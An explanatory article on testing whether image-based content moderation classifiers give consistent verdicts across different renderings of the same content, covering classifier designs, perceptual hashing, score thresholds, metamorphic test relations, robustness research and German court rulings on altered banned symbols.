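# Testing whether image-reading moderation classifiers give the same verdict when the same content looks different

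## How automated moderation reads an image

Automated content moderation uses software to decide whether material that people post online breaks a platform's rules. Much of that material is now posted as pictures: memes, screenshots of conversations, scanned pages, photographs of signs. A moderation classifier gives each item a verdict, such as allowed or flagged, under the platform's content policy, which sets out in writing what the platform forbids. These policies are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. The rules concern what an image depicts and what its words mean, but the software receives a grid of pixels, and many different grids can carry the same message. A platform or an outside researcher can measure whether the verdict stays the same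 across them.

### One sentence in four forms

The same sentence, such as "The picnic starts at noon," can appear in several forms. One person types it into a chat. Another takes a screenshot of the chat in dark mode, with pale letters on a black background. A third photographs the phone at a slight angle, with glare on the screen. A fourth puts the sentence in bold white capitals over a picture and posts it as a meme.

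*Content* means what a person takes from an image: its words, what it depicts, and what the two say together. A *rendering* is one visual form of that content, with its own font, colours, layout, size, compression and surroundings. The chat message on its screen, the screenshot and the photograph are renderings of the same content. The meme is another if its background is plain green, but over a photograph of a lawn in driving rain, the same five words become a joke, which changes the content.

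A tester picks one original, the *seed item*, and applies transformations to it. A transformation is a rule that turns one rendering into another, such as converting to greyscale or changing the font. If the classifier allows the seed item but flags its greyscale copy, or the reverse, the verdict has flipped.

### Before any judgement

Software first decodes the file into pixels and then usually shrinks the image. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the rule for the company's Claude models, which are multimodal models (language models that accept images as well as text). The software covers the image with patches of 28 by 28 pixels. A model on the standard tier accepts at most 1,568 patches, with no side longer than 1,568 pixels. An A4 page scanned at 1075 × 1520 pixels meets the length limit but needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, so the software shrinks it to 924 × 1307. A 1920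 × 1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456 × 819, which reduces letters 20 pixels tall to about 15. Newer Claude models have higher limits and, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, accept the same screenshot at full size.

The image a model processes depends on the settings as well as the model. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for its recent models and lets the developer choose a level of detail. GPT-6 Astra's default setting leaves the screenshot unchanged, while the low setting shrinks it to fit within 512 × 512 pixels, which reduces the 20-pixel letters to about 5 pixels. Two operators can therefore send the same file to the same model and have it process very different images. Anthropic converts PDF pages to images at dimensions the user does not control, so a scan inside a PDF may reach the model in a different form from the same scan sent as a JPEG.

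After the image is resized, the model encodes each patch as a list of numbers, and every later step uses those numbers. A wider margin shifts the letters relative to the patch grid, so a word that was inside one patch may now span two. A person would not notice the shift, but it changes the model's input, and testing is needed to find out whether the output changes too.

### Four designs

**OCR followed by a text classifier.** Optical character recognition (OCR) software finds the regions of an image that contain writing, separates them into lines, recognises the characters and outputs a string. A text classifier then scores the string as it would a typed message. Appearance can affect the verdict only through the string. If the dark-mode screenshot and the photograph both yield "The picnic starts at noon", the classifier has identical input. If glare makes the software read "noon" as "moon",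 the classifier scores a different sentence. The classifier does not receive the picture behind the words, so it cannot take account of the lawn in the rain or any other meaning that depends on combining image and text. The operator can look at the extracted string, which makes it fairly easy to tell an OCR error from a classification error.

A single-task image classifier judges a picture without extracting any text. Developers train a network on labelled pictures of, for example, nudity or violence. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the company's documentation for a classifier of child sexual abuse material, describes two steps. The software converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and then turns the embedding into a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. Colour, blur, framing and compression all feed into the embedding directly, because no text-extraction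 step filters them out first. Between the picture and the score, a tester can inspect only numbers. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such classifiers misjudge images because they learn visual features without reasoning about meaning, and that each new kind of harm requires costly retraining. The paper proposes a rival design, but its point about fixed categories holds regardless, since a nudity classifier cannot tell a tester whether a picture shows a picnic, however the picture is rendered.

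Some operators use **a multimodal model with the policy in its prompt**. The operator attaches the image and asks for a label, sometimes with an explanation, and can change the policy by editing the prompt. OpenAI reports that it can update the policies of its Safety Reasoner, a model of this kind, faster than it could retrain a classifier.

Majumdar and colleagues tried the approach on hand-labelled Bluesky posts. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.22 for the system Bluesky had deployed. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of violating posts that are caught. The gap is large, but only 2.7% of the posts broke the rules, so the comparison rests on about 27 violations. Their finding about policy wording is more relevant to stability. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to bare category names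 roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged. In this design, the policy text helps determine how readily the system flags a post, as a numerical cut-off does elsewhere.

An image's appearance can affect the verdict through resizing, division into patches and encoding. The model recognises and judges the words in one pass, and it produces no transcript unless the operator asks for one. OpenAI and Anthropic document weak spots in their own models, all involving ordinary properties of screenshots that have been passed between phones. OpenAI lists small text, rotated text, non-Latin alphabets, and graphs or text with varying colours or line styles. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression, especially when repeated, can make text hard to read.

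**Matching against a bank of known images.** Reviewers decide once that an image breaks the rules, and the software stores a fingerprint, or hash, of it. The software then compares the hashes of later uploads with the stored ones, without judging what the new images show. An ordinary file hash changes completely when one pixel changes, but a perceptual hash stays nearly the same under small alterations. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, recommends perceptual hashing for finding intimate images shared without consent in its *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice*.

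One such hash is Meta's PDQ. According to the documentation for a version on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software packages, the software shrinks the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels, discards colour, and smooths the result to a 64 × 64 grid. A discrete cosine transform then expresses the grid as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The software keeps the 16 × 16 coarsest patterns and writes one bit for each, 256 in total, according to whether its weight is above or below the median. Two images match if their hashes differ in at most 31 bits, whereas the hashes of two unrelated images would differ in about 128.

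Because the hash keeps only an image's coarse structure, mild compression usually changes it little, but a change of layout changes it substantially. The four picnic images share a sentence but almost nothing of their layout, so a bank that held the screenshot would probably not match the meme. Resizing can also affect the hash. According to its page on pkg.go.dev, another PDQ package may produce slightly different hashes from Meta's own program because the two use different resizing libraries.

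Hashes can also match pictures that are unrelated. *MONET* (2026), a paper on building a large image dataset, used a related 64-bit hash to remove duplicates and found unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit. A bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small on a uniform background, were grouped into one cluster. Screenshots from one app with different sentences in the same bubbles may be mistaken for duplicates in the same way.

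A bank also repeats the original decision on every match, even when that decision was wrong. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up a case in which Meta had wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. The software removed large numbers of copies. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

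Real systems mix these designs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes text classifiers that check the request, image classifiers that check any picture the user supplies, and a final check on the generated image. Omni-moderation, OpenAI's free moderation service, is also a hybrid. OpenAI built it on the multimodal model GPT-4o, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, but it returns scores for a fixed list of categories and doesn't take a policy from the developer. A tester who sees only the final verdict may not know which component produced it.

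### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers compute a score first and derive the verdict from it. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to omni-moderation, uses a frame from a war film as its example. The model scores the frame 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flags the first category but not the second. The response does not include the threshold, which is the score at which the verdict changes from allowed to flagged. A participant in the developer-forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* asked OpenAI to add it so that developers would not have to guess it.

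The classifier flags image x when its score s(x) is at least the threshold t. Suppose t is 0.50 and the picnic screenshot scores 0.52 under a hypothetical policy against picnics. If its greyscale copy scores 0.49, the verdict flips even though the score has changed by only 0.03. If another item scores 0.95 and its greyscale copy scores 0.60, the score has fallen by 0.35 but the verdict is the same. A verdict flips only when the score crosses the threshold, so the number of flips depends on how close the seed items' scores were to the threshold as well as how much the classifier's scores change. Two classifiers whose scores are equally unstable can produce very different flip counts if one was tested on more borderline items. Scores are therefore worth keeping when a service returns them.

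Services differ in what they return. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial services under ordinary image changes, and only omni-moderation returned a yes-or-no flag. Amazon Rekognition returns labels with confidence scores, and the researchers counted an image as unsafe if it received any label. Google's SafeSearch returns a likelihood in steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and they set the cutoff at "likely". Both choices are reasonable, but the researchers made them, not the services, and a different cutoff would have put different images near the edge. Matching also depends on a cutoff, since a copy at a distance of 31 bits matches and one at 32 does not.

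Thresholds can also become outdated when the model changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. If a tester collects the verdict on a seed item in March and the verdicts on its renderings in June, the tester could mistake the effect of an upgrade in between for an effect of appearance.

### Gaps in coverage

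A classifier may be unable to flag a harm in an image because its developers didn't build it to detect that harm in images. OpenAI's current guide lists thirteen categories for omni-moderation. Six apply to both text and images: sexual content, violence, graphic violence, self-harm, and the intent and instructions variants of self-harm. The other seven apply only to text: harassment, hate, illicit advice, a threatening or violent variant of each, and sexual content involving minors. Approved organisations can use a separate image classifier for the last category. According to the guide, all seven score 0 when a developer sends an image without text, but the war-film example shows a harassment score of about 0.001. It is better to check the field that lists which input types a score applies to, which is empty for harassment in that example.

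If a classifier enforcing the imaginary policy against picnics covers them only in text, it flags the typed message but allows the screenshot, the photograph and the meme, however crisp the lettering. It treats the three images consistently because it never scores any of them for picnics. From the verdicts alone, the difference between the typed message and the images looks like a flip, and the effect is the same for the people who see the post. The difference comes from the classifier's design, so training on more dark-mode screenshots would not fix it. Extracting the words with OCR and submitting them as text would, because the classifier checks text for picnics.

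It is easier to make the opposite mistake of scoring a classifier as perfectly robust when it cannot flag hateful images at all, since no transformation will change its verdict on one. UnsafeBench is a collection of images in eleven categories of harm, and Alecci and colleagues guarded against this mistake by keeping only sexual content, violence and self-harm when they tested omni-moderation on it. Tests of Bluesky's pipeline need the same care because, according to Majumdar and colleagues, Hive's software assigns the labels for sexual material, graphic media and self-harm, while human moderators assign those for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

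A table of the categories a model covers doesn't show how accurate the model is either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the model separates violating from permitted items in each category, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, and all are for text.

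## Deciding when the verdict should stay the same and when it should change

A changed verdict is an error only if both versions of the image deserve the same verdict. The tester has to decide whether they do before running the test. A list of harmless operations isn't enough, because an operation that preserves one picture's meaning can reverse another's. One German court acquitted a trader because the banned symbol on his goods had a line through it, and another upheld a demonstrator's conviction over the shape of a single letter.

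### Testing without an answer key

It is hard to test a classifier by comparing its verdicts with the correct ones, because correct verdicts take a lot of work to produce and people dispute them. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) describe how they built a set of 10,000 memes labelled hateful or not hateful. They trained annotators for four hours, ran three pilot rounds, collected several ratings of each meme and sent the worst disagreements to experts. Annotation took 27 minutes on average for each meme in the final set. A fresh group then labelled the test memes, and its answers matched the official labels 84.7% of the time.

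A tester who has no reliable source for what the output should be faces what software engineers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing is a way around it, and *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied it to text moderation. The tester alters an input by a fixed rule, runs the software on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs satisfy a relation specified beforehand, called the metamorphic relation. This can work without knowing the correct verdict, because people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive can still agree that changing its font doesn't change how offensive it is.

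If two renderings deserve the same verdict but the classifier allows one and flags the other, exactly one of those verdicts is wrong, although the test does not show which. If the verdicts agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, so agreement proves little about accuracy. A classifier that allows everything, for example, passes every test that requires the verdict to stay the same.

Moderation tests need more than one kind of relation. Suppose a policy forbids announcing picnics, and a chat contains the message "The picnic starts at noon". Switching the chat to dark mode doesn't change the announcement, so the verdict must stay the same, which makes this a *must-stay* relation.

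A tester might take a photograph of a picnic as the seed item, lay a plain box over it and widen the box step by step. Nobody knows what score a half-covered picnic should get, but covering more of it should not raise the score. This is a *one-way* relation, written s(T(x)) ≤ s(x), where x is the seed item, T the transformation and s the score. The inequality can also be reversed. For example, adding a second invitation below the first should not lower the score. If a service returns only verdicts, the tester can still check that the box never turns an allowed picture into a flagged one, but this check is weaker because a score can rise a long way without crossing the threshold.

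In a *must-change* relation, the alteration changes whether the item breaks the policy. A large stamp reading "CANCELLED" over the invitation does this, since the picture no longer announces a picnic. The tester should write down the verdict expected for each version (flagged before the stamp, allowed after it), because a classifier that allows the invitation and flags the cancellation has also changed its verdict but got both wrong. Must-change relations therefore take more work to prepare, since someone has to know which version breaks the rule.

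### Why the set of transformations needs limits

Invariance is always invariance to something. Let A be a list of transformations, such as converting to greyscale, adding a white border of a given width and switching to dark mode. A classifier f is invariant across A if

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every T in A and every seed item x.

A vendor who calls a classifier "robust" without supplying A has not yet made a claim that anyone can test.

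Tiny changes can't all go into A, because they add up. Each pixel of an ordinary greyscale picture has a brightness between 0 and 255, and a change of one level is practically invisible. Suppose a tester requires the verdict to stay the same whenever each pixel changes by at most one level, whatever the starting picture. At most 255 such steps will turn the picnic meme into any other picture of the same size. Since the verdict must stay the same at every step, a classifier could meet this requirement only by giving every picture of that size the same verdict as the meme.

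The remedy is to measure every change from the seed item and to cap the total. A screenshot may stay readable after either shrinking or heavy compression but become unreadable after both, so a test that combines transformations should list the combination as a separate entry in A, with its own legibility check. A changed verdict on an unreadable image isn't evidence against the classifier, since no reader could make out the content either.

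Wang and colleagues test a change only if it preserves the meaning, resembles what real users do and is clearly defined. They cite research in which 44% of the test cases produced by leading methods for altering text had a changed meaning or broken grammar. A tester who uses such cases in a test that requires the verdict to stay the same will report errors that the classifier didn't make.

### When a classifier is too steady

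Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change to an image a nuisance if a trusted judge, such as a person, gives the same label before and after it, and semantic if the judge's label changes. A classifier is too sensitive if its verdict changes after a nuisance change, and over-invariant if its verdict stays the same after a semantic one. A flip rate cannot reveal over-invariance, because the verdict doesn't flip.

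The researchers showed how far the fault can go by building an image classifier that runs backwards as well as forwards. When run forwards, it converts a photograph into a long list of numbers. Some of these are scores for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the rest do not affect the decision. The researchers joined the class scores from one photograph to the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network was about as accurate as two common designs of the time, with an error rate on ImageNet of 29.5% against their 28.7% and 30.4%. A search for similar images on a conventional network found the same failure.

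Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to label the training pictures correctly, but not for using the rest of the evidence. The same reasoning applies to moderation. If nearly every training picture that contains a banned symbol is a violation, the symbol alone predicts the label, and training doesn't reward the classifier for detecting a line drawn through it.

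Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it miss changes that should alter its verdict. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), using MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Developers had trained models to keep their answer as long as no pixel changed by more than a fixed share of the brightness range. The researchers looked for changes within that limit that turned one digit into another. Their program took an image, found the most similar image of a different digit, and altered the original to look more like it. They also altered some images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

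When changes were limited to 40% of the brightness range, people saw a new digit in 37 of 100 automatically altered images and in 88% of the hand-made ones. One of the tested models came with a mathematical guarantee that its accuracy on the test images would stay at 87% or more under any change within that limit. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images, but its answers matched the labels people gave the altered versions on only 63% of those images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but the limit was wide enough to allow changes that turned one digit into another.

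Models trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and all the models trained to resist changes did worse than one with no such training. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than those that weren't.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a moderation service. The digit images are tiny, and a limit on changes in pixel brightness is a rough measure of whether two images look the same. Training on cropped and recompressed memes is different, and one of Tramèr and colleagues' experiments suggests that it is less dangerous. They added small rotations and shifts to the training, which do not change which digit is shown, and the resulting models agreed with people more often. Models trained against large brightness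 changes still agreed with people less often than the unhardened model did. The harm seems to come mainly from teaching a model to ignore the wrong things, so it matters who chooses what it should ignore, and how they choose.

Testers can't produce that list with a formula. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, anyone could label a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. A tester therefore can't set a cut-off on pixel differences and assume that every altered image below it still has the same content.

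### Memes in pairs

Kiela and colleagues built their benchmark around edits that must change the verdict. They took memes that annotators had judged hateful and looked for the smallest replacement of the picture or the words that would make each meme harmless, which they call a benign confounder. They illustrate the idea with a meme that is only rude, a photograph of a skunk captioned "love the way you smell today". Replacing the skunk with roses turns the meme into a compliment, and keeping the skunk but changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" turns it into a remark about skunks.

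A classifier that reads only the words gives the skunk and rose memes the same verdict, because their words are identical, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that looks only at the picture likewise gets one of the two skunk memes wrong. A system has to combine words and picture to get the original and both variants right. Memes that are hateful only in combination make up 40% of the test set, and harmless variants make up another 40%, split evenly between changed pictures and changed words. Another 10% are hateful through words or picture alone, and the last 10% are random harmless memes.

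In 2020, the best text-only model classified 62.8% of the test memes correctly and the best multimodal model 69.5%, while guessing would score 50%. Those models are obsolete, but the pairing still works as a test of current ones. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a pair of memes that both use the word "blast". The word suggests an explosion over a photograph of a man in traditional dress, which makes the meme a racist stereotype, but it means a good time over a picture of friends dancing at a party.

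Kiela and colleagues could not republish pictures of unknown ownership, so annotators first replaced the original background of each meme with a licensed stock photograph, and discarded the meme if no photograph preserved its meaning. Later, annotators replaced backgrounds again to remove the hateful meaning. Both steps used the same operation, so only a person looking at the result could tell whether the verdict should stay the same or change. A table of expectations therefore cannot have a fixed entry for "replace the background".

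### What courts and policies have decided

German criminal law is helpful here because its courts have had to state in writing when changing a picture's appearance changes what it expresses. Section 86a of the criminal code prohibits the use of symbols of banned organisations, including Nazi symbols. According to Stegbauer (2007), the prohibition extends beyond political use so that the public does not get used to seeing the symbols. Read literally, Section 86a would cover a swastika with a bar through it.

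A Stuttgart court did read it that way. It fined a mail-order trader 3,600 euros for selling badges, stickers and T-shirts with crossed-out swastikas (DW, *Anti-Nazi Images*, 2007). The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) acquitted him (BGH, 2007). It held that the offence does not cover a depiction that obviously and unambiguously expresses opposition to the organisation, and that punishing such protest would raise constitutional doubts. Tests of a classifier that enforces this rule need a must-change relation, in which adding a bold bar to a bare symbol changes the verdict from flagged to allowed.

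The court required that an observer be able to recognise the opposition at first glance. If the bar is so thin that only the swastika is visible from some distance, the exemption may not apply. Shrinking an image has much the same effect as stepping back from it, so a badge that is plainly a protest at full size may show only the symbol as a thumbnail. Shrinking belongs under must-stay for most seed items, but the correct verdict for a badge like this can change with its size.

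Words next to a picture can also reverse its meaning. One of the trader's designs adapted the familiar anti-litter sign to show a figure dropping a swastika into the bin. A far-right group took over the design and added a caption saying that such propaganda amused it and that it would march on. Although the drawing was the same, the BGH considered the group's version clearly criminal. It also found the protest insufficient on a CD cover that showed Hitler beside an unaltered swastika and hinted at anti-fascist lyrics only on the back. The Stuttgart judges had wondered whether the litter figure's outstretched arm might be a Nazi salute, but the BGH replied that remote, theoretical interpretations don't make a clear picture ambiguous. Testers could apply the same standard when they disagree over labels.

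The Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG) reached the opposite result on a subtler change in *Verwendung der einfachen Sigrune als nationalsozialistisches Kennzeichen* (2026). A man at a Munich demonstration against coronavirus policy carried a placard mocking Bavaria's premier, Söder. He had drawn the S of the name as a Sig rune, a letter shaped like a lightning bolt that was once the badge of a Hitler Youth organisation. The court upheld the conviction but ordered a new decision on the sentence. It accepted that a viewer could work out the critical intent, but only through reasoning that was not immediately obvious.

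On that placard, changing only the shape of a letter introduced a banned symbol. If OCR software reads the rune as an ordinary S, the text classifier receives the same sentence as before and returns the same verdict. Under a blanket rule that font changes must never change the verdict, this would count as a success. Reviewers can also make mistakes. The police officer responsible for protecting the demonstration did not know at first that the single rune was illegal.

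Section 86a comes fairly close to making some material illegal in any form, which would let must-stay hold without exception. The Bundestag's *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* explains that since 1994 the section has also covered signs that look confusingly similar to a banned one, so redrawing a symbol slightly does not make it lawful. But in BGH (2009), the court decided that a Nazi slogan translated into another language is not confusingly similar to the original. The statute also exempts uses such as civic education, research and reporting on history. Testers therefore still need a set A for this ban, which includes small redrawings and leaves out translation. The ban does not bind a platform elsewhere, whose own hate-speech rule may well treat a translated slogan like the original.

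Whether blurring a nude image should change the verdict depends on what the rule protects. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke down the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 elementary rules. Some of these allow sensitive content behind a warning screen or an age restriction, but those are controls on how the platform displays a picture, unlike a blur added by the person posting. If a rule is meant to spare viewers from seeing a naked body, a one-way relation fits: the nudity score should not rise as more of the body is covered, and at some point the verdict may properly change. This relation holds only if the cover adds nothing of its own, and a black bar over someone in a swimsuit can suggest nudity that was never there.

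Rules that protect the person depicted need a different expected result. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-made sexual image of an Indian public figure that Meta removed under its bullying and harassment policy. Blurring the body would leave her just as recognisable, so under that policy it is safer to expect the verdict to stay the same.

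The right verdict on a screenshot can depend on whether it was shared to condemn or report what it shows. One rule in Lu and colleagues' inventory prohibits content that depicts, advocates or mocks sexual violence, but makes an exception for content shared to condemn it or raise awareness. If the condemnation is visible in the image, say as a heading above the screenshot, the tester can require the verdict to change when the condemnation is added or removed. Often, though, the purpose is visible only in the accompanying post, or nowhere. Lu and colleagues call a case underdetermined when missing context could change the outcome, and the context they supply is the audience and the purpose. Models have trouble recognising such cases. The best of ten scored 64.5 out of 100 at telling them from decidable ones, on a measure that weights both kinds equally. A tester who gives the classifier only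 the image cannot fairly expect it to apply an exception that depends on a purpose the image doesn't show.

News value works similarly. In a case about protests in Colombia, the Oversight Board overturned Facebook's removal of a post in which demonstrators chanted a slur. The Board noted that the protesters used the slur once, in a chant aimed mainly at the president, and that social media gave people a way to share information where outlets for political expression were limited. These reasons concern the country and the moment, so altering the picture would not reproduce them.

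**Strikethrough and emphasis.** Striking out a word usually withdraws it. If "noon" is struck out in "The picnic starts at noon" and "one" is written above it, the picnic starts at one, but OCR software that drops the line may output both times. Emphasis is harder to classify. In "I never said Anna cancelled the picnic", underlining "said" suggests that the speaker implied it, while underlining "Anna" suggests that somebody else cancelled it. Underlining the whole sentence suggests neither. A tester who wants to include emphasis has to decide for each sentence whether the verdict should change.

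**Content too faint to notice.** A caption that has faded until no viewer can read it is no longer part of the content, so the score for a prohibited caption should not rise as the caption fades. Some operators will still want to flag words that only software can detect, since a viewer might brighten the picture and the poster may have hidden them on purpose. That policy is defensible, but operators must write it down before the test, or the tester will count its intended effect as a false alarm. Conversely, when a disclaimer over a prohibited image condemns it, the score should not fall as the disclaimer fades, because a disclaimer too faint to notice may not count as condemnation, just as a hair-thin bar through a swastika may not.

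### Uniform treatment and judgement by context

Renate Künast, a Green member of the German parliament, went to court to make Facebook treat copies of a meme alike. The meme, which users had circulated on the platform, showed her picture and name with a false quotation. Heuking's *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024) recounts that it quoted her as telling Germans that integration begins with learning Turkish. The regional court, LG Frankfurt, listed the variants in an April 2022 judgment. They differed in resolution, cropping, colour filter, frame, underlining, typing errors and quotation marks. Some had text added or missing, and some differed only in pixels that the eye could not detect. A system based on exact file hashes would treat each variant as a new picture, and the person defamed would have to report them one at a time.

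The appeal court upheld the order against Meta in January 2024. HateAid (2024), the organisation that supported Künast's claim, reports that the judges discussed at length when two items count as the same in substance, and required the platform to stop the meme's rapid spread. According to the trade publication Titelschutzanzeiger, the judges allowed a further appeal on whether and when a platform must check for content with the same meaning. The case came before the BGH on 18 February 2025 (HateAid, *Letzte Instanz BGH*, 2025). Whatever the scope of the legal duty, the Frankfurt list provides candidates, drawn from real posts, for changes that should leave the verdict the same. The entry for added text needs more care, because a copy with "she never said this" printed across it has the same face, name and quotation but corrects the lie.

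A policy of case-by-case review also fails if the reviews don't happen. When a user reported the AI-made sexual image, Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the post and added the image to a matching bank only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

Banking an image by mistake can lead the software to remove copies of it, as happened with the cartoon about police violence. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before an image entered that bank. The software removed one user's cartoon 16 months after the user posted it, when it had three views. The wave of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later. An invariance test would not have revealed the mistake,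 because the software gave identical images the same verdict and its flip rate on those copies would have been zero. The Board considered the stakes of such mistakes especially high for political speech that criticises the state.

Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023), keeps the banks and adds safeguards. More teams were to adopt a feature that pauses a banked item after enough successful appeals, and reviewers move wrongly banked images to an "ignore" bank that protects later copies. Meta declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that they would mislead without context, so outsiders can't check how often a bank applies the same wrong verdict to every copy. Treating all copies the same did make the error easier to repair. Once Meta had corrected the entry, it reversed all the remaining removals and the penalties attached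 to them.

Judging by context can avoid such mistakes but introduces inconsistency. Majumdar and colleagues found that including rules and exceptions in the prompt raised models' F1 scores by up to 25%, which supports giving a model the full policy. They also compared two models given the same full policy. When one classified a post as rude and the other classified it as safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it. Two near-identical posts could get different verdicts in this way, which is what Künast objected to.

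The Oversight Board's charter requires Meta to consider extending each of the Board's decisions to "identical content with parallel context", and a tester can turn that phrase into a procedure. If the tester changes only the image's appearance and keeps the context fixed, the defenders of uniform treatment are right, and the verdict should stay the same by default. When the same image appears with a different purpose or audience, the policy's exceptions determine whether the verdict should change. If a test varies both at once, nobody can tell which change altered the verdict. The two positions still conflict over banks, which act on the image alone and so treat a news report and an endorsement alike. An operator should therefore bank only images that no ordinary context would excuse.

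Whether the verdict should change sometimes depends only on the wording of a rule. Meta told the Board that its policy on graphic violence did not apply to cartoons. Under such a rule, a filter that turns a photograph of an assault into a drawing changes the correct verdict, even though a viewer sees the same assault. A tester who relied on intuition about meaning would have wrongly labelled this case "must-stay".

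The table below gives starting entries, which the operator should adapt to its own policy. The tester should complete the table before seeing any verdicts, because a flip is easy to justify afterwards.

| Transformation | Expected relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dark mode, or another ordinary font | Must stay | Words and picture keep their meaning |
| Mild compression, new frame or colour filter, still legible | Must stay | Typical variants of one meme, as in the LG Frankfurt list |
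| One letter redrawn as a banned symbol | Must change: allowed to flagged | The letter's shape adds prohibited content |
| Bold bar drawn through a banned symbol | Must change: flagged to allowed, if the policy permits protest | Opposition is obvious at first glance |
| Shrinking a picture with a thin bar or small disclaimer | Must stay while the bar or disclaimer is visible; otherwise expect flagged | Viewers may see only the symbol |
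| Cropping out a condemning heading | Must change: allowed to flagged, if the exception depended on the heading | The visible purpose has gone |
| Widening a plain cover over nudity | One way: nudity score must not rise | Viewers see less of the body |
| The same cover, under a harassment rule | Must stay while the person is recognisable | The target is the same |
| Fading a prohibited caption | One way: score must not rise | Fewer viewers can read it |
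| Fading a disclaimer over a prohibited image | One way: score must not fall | The prohibited part becomes more prominent |
| Striking out or underlining words | Decide for each sentence | The mark may withdraw or alter the claim |
| Replacing the background picture | Decide for each result | The new picture may preserve or reverse the meaning |
| Translating a slogan | Decide from the policy | A symbol ban and a hate-speech rule may differ |
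| Turning a photograph into a drawing | Decide from the policy | Some rules exempt cartoons |
| Same image, different purpose or audience | None from pixels alone; supply the context or expect referral to a person | The exception depends on facts outside the image |
| *Further transformation:* | *Stay, one way (which?), change (from what to what?) or none:* | *Policy clause relied on:* |

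## Producing many renderings of one piece of content

To produce a new rendering, a tester can have software redraw the source (the typed text, web page or PDF) in another font, width or theme. The tester can also alter the pixels of a finished image, for example by blurring it or removing its colour. Both methods can produce "larger text" or "dark mode", but the resulting images differ, and a fault in the classifier may show up in only one of them.

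### Drawing again or altering the pixels

*RAGOCR* (2026), a paper on compressing text by turning it into pictures, gives the arithmetic for plain text on a blank canvas. If the canvas is w pixels wide with a margin of m pixels on each side, and the average character is c pixels wide, a line holds at most

M = ⌊(w − 2m) / c⌋

characters, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the text wraps into n lines of height ℓ, the image is 2m + nℓ pixels tall.

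Redrawing text at a larger size can also move its line breaks, so a changed verdict could come from the size or the wrapping. On a canvas 240 pixels wide with 20-pixel margins, a line holds 20 characters if each is 10 pixels wide. "The picnic starts at" fits on the first line, and "noon" drops to the second. With characters 16 pixels wide, a line holds only 12, and the sentence takes three lines. If the tester instead enlarges the finished two-line image by 60%, the letters reach the same size but the line breaks stay where they were. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew exam-style questions on images 800 pixels wide for *VISTA-Bench* and had two multimodal models answer them. Accuracy was lowest at 9 points and best at around 32 to 48, then levelled off or slipped at 64, which they attribute to extra line wrapping.

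Inverting the pixels of a light screenshot also gives a different image from an app's own dark theme. Inversion turns every profile photo into a negative, while the dark theme leaves the photos alone and often uses pale grey on dark grey instead of white on black.

Redrawing can change anything that software sets before it produces pixels, such as fonts, line and page breaks, the theme, and the language of the buttons, and it keeps letters sharp at every size. The method misses faults that depend on what happens to an image afterwards, such as glare or repeated compression. It can also add errors, such as an empty box where a font lacks a character. Liu and colleagues found that simple rendering could make code and formulas unreadable, so they used typesetting software, had a model compare each image with its source, and sent the poor ones to people.

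Pixel changes work on any image, including a meme whose original file nobody has. Alecci and colleagues tested commercial services this way. But software that only alters pixels can't rewrap a paragraph or recover detail missing from the file. A classifier could therefore pass every pixel test and still fail when the same text is wrapped into narrow columns.

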